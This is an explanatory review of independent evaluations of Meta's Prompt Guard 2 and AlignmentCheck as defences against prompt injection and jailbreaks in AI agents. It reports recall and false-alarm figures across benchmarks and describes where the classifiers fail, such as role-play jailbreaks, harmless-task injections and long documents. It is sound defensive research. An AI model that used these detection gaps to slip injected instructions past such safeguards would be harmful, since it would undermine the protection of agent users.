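Prompt Guard 2 and AlignmentCheck together cut successful attacks by 90%. AlignmentCheck accounts for most of that reduction and most of the loss in utility. Adding it to Prompt Guard 2 lowers the attack success rate by 5.78 percentage points and utility by 4.33 points. Adding Prompt Guard 2 to AlignmentCheck stops 39% of the remaining attacks and lowers utility by only 0.41 points, so Prompt Guard 2 is still worth having where AlignmentCheck is already running.

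Attacks that got past one of the two safeguards were somewhat more likely than average to get past the other. Prompt Guard 2 let through 43% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, and AlignmentCheck let through 16%. If their misses had been independent, about 7% would have got past both, for an attack success rate of 1.2%. The actual rate was 1.75%.

With both safeguards running, the agents completed 10.6% fewer tasks than with no defence. A developer would probably accept that loss for an agent that can send money, but might not for one that only summarises public web pages.

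## What independent tests found

Meta's jailbreak benchmark is private, so researchers outside Meta have tested Prompt Guard 2 on other data. It raised few false alarms in most of these tests, but the share of attacks it caught ranged from about 1% to 100%.

### Replayed agent tasks

Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, compared fifteen detectors on the text that an agent's tools return. The AgentDojo benchmark comes with the correct sequence of tool calls for each of its 97 tasks. Liu ran these calls without an LLM and recorded the 339 outputs. None contained an attack, so any alarm was a false positive.

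Liu then planted AgentDojo's attacks in the simulated data, ran the same calls again and labelled an output as injected if it differed from the clean version. Searching the outputs for the attack text missed real injections because AgentDojo reformats long passages.

Further tests used two other benchmarks, τ-bench and BIPIA. τ-bench simulates customer service for a retailer and an airline. Liu added attacks to its product names, which a marketplace seller could write. BIPIA hides instructions in emails, tables and answers to programming questions.

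Liu followed Meta's advice for each classifier. For Prompt Guard 1, that meant adding the injection and jailbreak probabilities. The table shows false alarms at the default threshold of 0.5.

| | Prompt Guard 1 | 86M model | 22M model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless AgentDojo outputs flagged | 31.9% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo tasks blocked | 53.6% | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Harmless τ-bench outputs flagged | 4.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
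| Recall at 1% FPR, AgentDojo | 9.5% | 69.4% | 60.9% |
| Recall at 1% FPR, τ-bench | 2.9% | 57.9% | 60.8% |
| Recall at 1% FPR, BIPIA | 36.0% | 10.4% | 31.7% |

A task counts as blocked if the classifier flags any of its harmless outputs. Prompt Guard 1 would have blocked more than half of the tasks with no attacker present, while the 86M model would have blocked two.

The AgentDojo recall figures cover three wordings of the attack. On five other wordings, the 86M model caught 78.8% of attacks and the 22M model 63.6%, so their results don't depend on one favourable wording. But Liu points out that AgentDojo's attacks are explicit instructions to the model, the kind Prompt Guard 2 is designed to detect.

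Prompt Guard 1's recall of 9.5% is hard to reconcile with the 67.6% attack prevention rate that Meta measured on the same benchmark. Meta does not state in its model card which of the classifier's scores it used. Using the jailbreak score alone would probably have raised fewer false alarms, which may explain part of the difference.

Liu also tested Li and Liu's InjecGuard under its later name, PIGuard. It would have blocked 59.8% of the AgentDojo tasks, and at 1% FPR it caught only 2.1% of the attacks. Two general-purpose LLMs with 7 and 8 billion parameters, which also received the user's request, caught 57.4% and 55.3%. Both Prompt Guard 2 models did better than these LLMs with far less computation.

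Two detectors released in 2026 for agent inputs did better still. Horizon-Labs' detector caught 82.2% of attacks on AgentDojo and all of them on τ-bench, while Wolf Defender caught 73.8% and 90.8%. Both flagged fewer than 1% of harmless outputs at their default thresholds. Horizon-Labs trained its detector on injections planted in documents and tool outputs, and Liu found none of the test attacks in the public datasets used to train it. Each detector has 308 million parameters in total, only slightly more than the 86M model's total, so they are probably a better starting point for developers who want to screen tool outputs.

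All the recall figures are somewhat optimistic, because Liu set each 1% threshold on the same harmless outputs used in the test.

### The price of the narrower definition

Prompt Guard 1 had the highest recall of Meta's classifiers on only one of the three benchmarks, BIPIA. Some BIPIA attacks ask the model to do an unrelated, harmless task. Prompt Guard 2's definition treats such a request as benign unless it contains an explicit override, but the request fits the injection label that Meta dropped. Prompt Guard 1 caught 39% of these attacks, while most of the other detectors caught 20% or less.

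The definition cannot explain the whole difference. The 22M model uses the same definition as the 86M model, yet its overall recall on BIPIA was only 4.3 percentage points below Prompt Guard 1's. The 86M model may also have given high scores to a few harmless documents. BIPIA has 1,200 harmless documents, so the 1% threshold depends on the 12 with the highest scores.

Recall at 1% FPR measures only how well a classifier ranks attacks above harmless texts. The 22M model could rank many BIPIA attacks highly but score them below 0.5, so a developer using the default threshold would miss them.

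Lan, Kaul and colleagues at eBay tested both Prompt Guard 2 models on 47,611 inputs in *From Detection to Decision* (2026). The BIPIA benchmark supplied 86% of the attacks. At the default threshold, the 86M model missed 93.2% of attacks and the 22M model missed 90.8%.

Both models also missed many attacks outside BIPIA. Even if the 86M model missed every BIPIA attack, the totals imply that it also missed at least 3,044 of the 5,906 other attacks, or just over half. By the same calculation, the 22M model missed at least about a third of them.

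False alarms were also far more common than in Liu's test, at 10.0% for the 86M model and 14.3% for the 22M model. At a 1% false-positive rate, recall was only 1.2% and 0.9%, respectively. Nearly all the harmless inputs came from PIDS-Bench, which includes harmless prompts designed to be difficult. The figures therefore mostly compare BIPIA's attacks with difficult prompts from PIDS-Bench, which is a harsher test than Liu's comparison with clean BIPIA documents. Lan and colleagues caution that their mix of inputs does not represent real traffic.

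Recall fell much further in tests for web-browsing agents, but the redesign lost no useful detection there, because neither version did better than guessing. *WebAgentGuard* (2026) reports a recall of 33.1% for Prompt Guard 1 and 2.1% for the 86M model. The accuracy and precision in the same table imply that Prompt Guard 1 also flagged about 33% of the harmless inputs, and the 86M model about 2%.

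### Results by type of attack

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, tested the 86M model on about 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets. The model flagged 0.4% of the harmless prompts. The table compares it, at the same false positive rate, with Fomin's own detector, which uses the internal activity of an 8-billion-parameter LLM.

| Type of attack | 86M model | Fomin's detector | Within Prompt Guard 2's stated task? |
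|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 48.5% | 20.4% | If they explicitly override instructions |
| Indirect injections | 37.3% | 20.5% | If they explicitly override instructions |
| Extraction attempts | 100% | 11.5% | If they explicitly override instructions |
| Plain harmful requests | 36.7% | 45.8% | No |

Missing a plain harmful request, such as one asking how to get a gun illegally, is not an error by Meta's definition. Many of the other misses may not be errors either, because the jailbreaks include role-play scenarios that can steer a model without telling it to disregard anything, and the indirect injections include BIPIA's. The 48.5% and 37.3% figures therefore measure the protection a developer would get against these datasets, but they understate how well the classifier does the narrower job Meta set for it.

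The 86M model's lead in three categories is more convincing because Fomin works for the security company Zenity and was presenting a competing method. The paper's introduction says Fomin's method leads on indirect attacks at matched false positive rates, but the matched figures show Prompt Guard 2 ahead.

The perfect score on extraction attempts needs more caution. In these samples, a user tries to get a model to reveal a secret password. Every sample has the same system prompt, which tells the model never to reveal the password, whatever instructions the user gives. Fomin joined the system prompt and the user's message into one text, so the classifier may have reacted to the system prompt rather than the user's message. Protect AI's classifier also flagged 100% of these samples, although it caught only 8% of indirect injections.

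Other evidence suggests that Prompt Guard 2 detects such attempts well. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Prompt Guard 2* reports a recall of 97.3% on data from Gandalf, a game in which players try to trick a chatbot into revealing a password. Mozilla.ai used the classifier's default decision and presumably the 86M model, which is the default in its software.

Mozilla.ai measured a false positive rate of 3.2% for Prompt Guard 2 on NotInject, a set of 339 harmless sentences containing trigger words. This is a large improvement over Prompt Guard 1, which almost always flagged these sentences, but it is a rough estimate. The unrounded figure does not correspond to a whole number of errors in 339 sentences, so Mozilla.ai probably tested only part of the set. Three errors in 95 sentences would fit.

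Mozilla.ai's third result is an F1 of 0.235 on a dataset from the company deepset. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of alarms that are correct:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only when both precision and recall are high. If the classifier raised no false alarms on this dataset, an F1 of 0.235 means it caught 13.3% of the attacks. Fomin describes the dataset as a mixture of attempts to override instructions and prompts that elicit political bias. The political bias prompts need not contain an override.

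*The Mirror Design Pattern* (2026) tested the 22M model on 524 inputs, with similar results. The model caught 110 of 248 attacks (44.4% recall) and flagged 14 of 276 harmless inputs (5.1%).

### Long documents

*LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on documents of thousands to tens of thousands of tokens and found that Prompt Guard 2 had a very high rate of false alarms. In the synthetic part of the test, it flagged 41% of harmless résumés, 73% of code changes, 75% of academic papers and 95% of email threads. On real documents, its false positive rate ranged from 46% to 100%. It missed almost no attacks, but it flagged too many harmless documents to be of much use as a filter.

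The explanation may lie in whether the researchers split the documents to fit the 512-token limit. *LongPIBench* does not state the model size, the threshold or any splitting method for its main results. It tests splitting in a separate experiment, as a way to help detectors that may struggle with a whole document at once. This suggests that the main results came from unsplit documents.

The classifier may have processed inputs far longer than Meta intended, and its scores on them could be unreliable. The researchers probably did not cut each document off after 512 tokens, because the classifier would then have missed attacks placed later in the document.

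Splitting has a cost of its own, since false alarms add up across segments. With an FPR of *p* per segment, the probability of at least one alarm in *n* independent segments is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With *p* at 1%, this predicts that the classifier would flag 18.2% of 10,000-token papers, which have twenty segments each. To flag 75% of such papers, it would need an FPR of about 6.7% per segment. In Liu's test, the 86M model flagged only 0.1% of 7,504 short passages from emails, web pages and software documentation. At that rate, it would flag 2% of harmless twenty-segment documents.

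Rare errors adding up therefore cannot explain the result, unless these documents contain passages that are unusually likely to trigger alarms. That remains possible, since smaller segments raised the FPR of most detectors in the separate experiment. Prompt Guard 1's results are also puzzling. It flagged at most 4% of the harmless documents and missed between 33% and 100% of the attacks, depending on the type of document, whereas in Liu's test it raised more false alarms than Prompt Guard 2. The study is a good reason to test Prompt Guard 2 on long documents before using it, but its figures are a poor guide to the results developers would get if they split the text.

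For long texts, developers can directly control the false-positive rate per document by setting the threshold using the highest segment score in each harmless document. An attack can also be split between two segments. Overlapping the segments reduces this risk but requires more computation and creates more chances of a false alarm.

### Choosing a threshold

A developer who sets a threshold from a sample of harmless inputs needs a large sample. With 1,000 inputs, the threshold for a 1% false-positive rate depends on the ten highest scores. An equally reliable threshold for a 0.1% rate would need about 10,000 inputs.

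The default threshold of 0.5 can be too strict or too lenient, depending on the data. In *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026), the 86M model caught 13.6% of attacks while flagging 0.08% of harmless inputs. Its AUC was 0.931, so it generally scored attacks higher than harmless inputs, but most attacks still scored below 0.5. A lower threshold would have caught more of them and caused some more false alarms. On Lan and colleagues' data, the default already flagged 10% of harmless inputs, and a lower threshold would have flagged more.

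Rescaling the scores does not solve this problem. Lan and colleagues tried temperature scaling, which divides a classifier's raw output by a constant to make its probabilities less extreme. This doesn't change the order of the scores, so recall at any given FPR stays the same. The attacks that the 86M model missed had an average score of 0.011 before rescaling, so the model labeled many of them benign with high confidence.

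The researchers also tried sending uncertain cases to a larger LLM, GPT-5.5. To miss no more than 1% of attacks, they had to send it 91.9% of the inputs that the 86M model screened, and the combined system still blocked 40.6% of harmless inputs. That rate was high partly because they had set GPT-5.5 to put avoiding missed attacks above almost everything else.

The smaller model may also save less time than Meta reported. In Lan and colleagues' setup, the 22M model averaged 45.8 milliseconds per input and the 86M model averaged 43.8. Developers can check the difference by timing both on their own hardware.

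### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning, which Meta still recommends, can raise recall considerably, but it can also bring back false alarms. In *Defusing Explosive Prompts*, researchers trained the 86M model for three passes through their data. Its recall on ordinary indirect injections hidden in Wikipedia text rose from 24.5% after the first pass to 79.5% after the third. During training, false alarms on harmless Wikipedia text also rose, from 0% to 47%, while those on every other source stayed at or below 3%. An overall false-positive rate could easily have hidden this increase, so developers should check each kind of text separately and stop training when false alarms start to rise.

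Fine-tuning can also teach a classifier to recognise particular attacks without preparing it for variations. In *PromptSleuth* (2025), a fine-tuned Prompt Guard 2 classified every prompt in its original dataset correctly, then missed 85 of 100 attacks with the same structure but different content. Developers can test for this by keeping some kinds of attack out of the training data.

These tests mostly used attacks that were not designed to evade Prompt Guard 2, so the adapted attacks that Meta warns about would probably lower its recall further.

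### Availability

Both Prompt Guard 2 models are available on Hugging Face to developers who accept the Llama 4 licence. In August 2026, the hosting company Groq also offered the 22M model as a preview, for $0.03 per million tokens.

Prompt Guard 1 is still in use, although Meta has advised users to migrate. In September 2026, Hugging Face listed 4.5 million downloads for it. That figure covers only the previous 30 days, according to the definition quoted in *Model download statistics*, a thread on the site's forum. In May, the 22M model's page showed 7,722 monthly downloads.

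Both figures count downloads, not users. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the site counts every request for certain files, such as a model's configuration file. An automated system that requests the file each time it starts can add thousands of downloads by itself.
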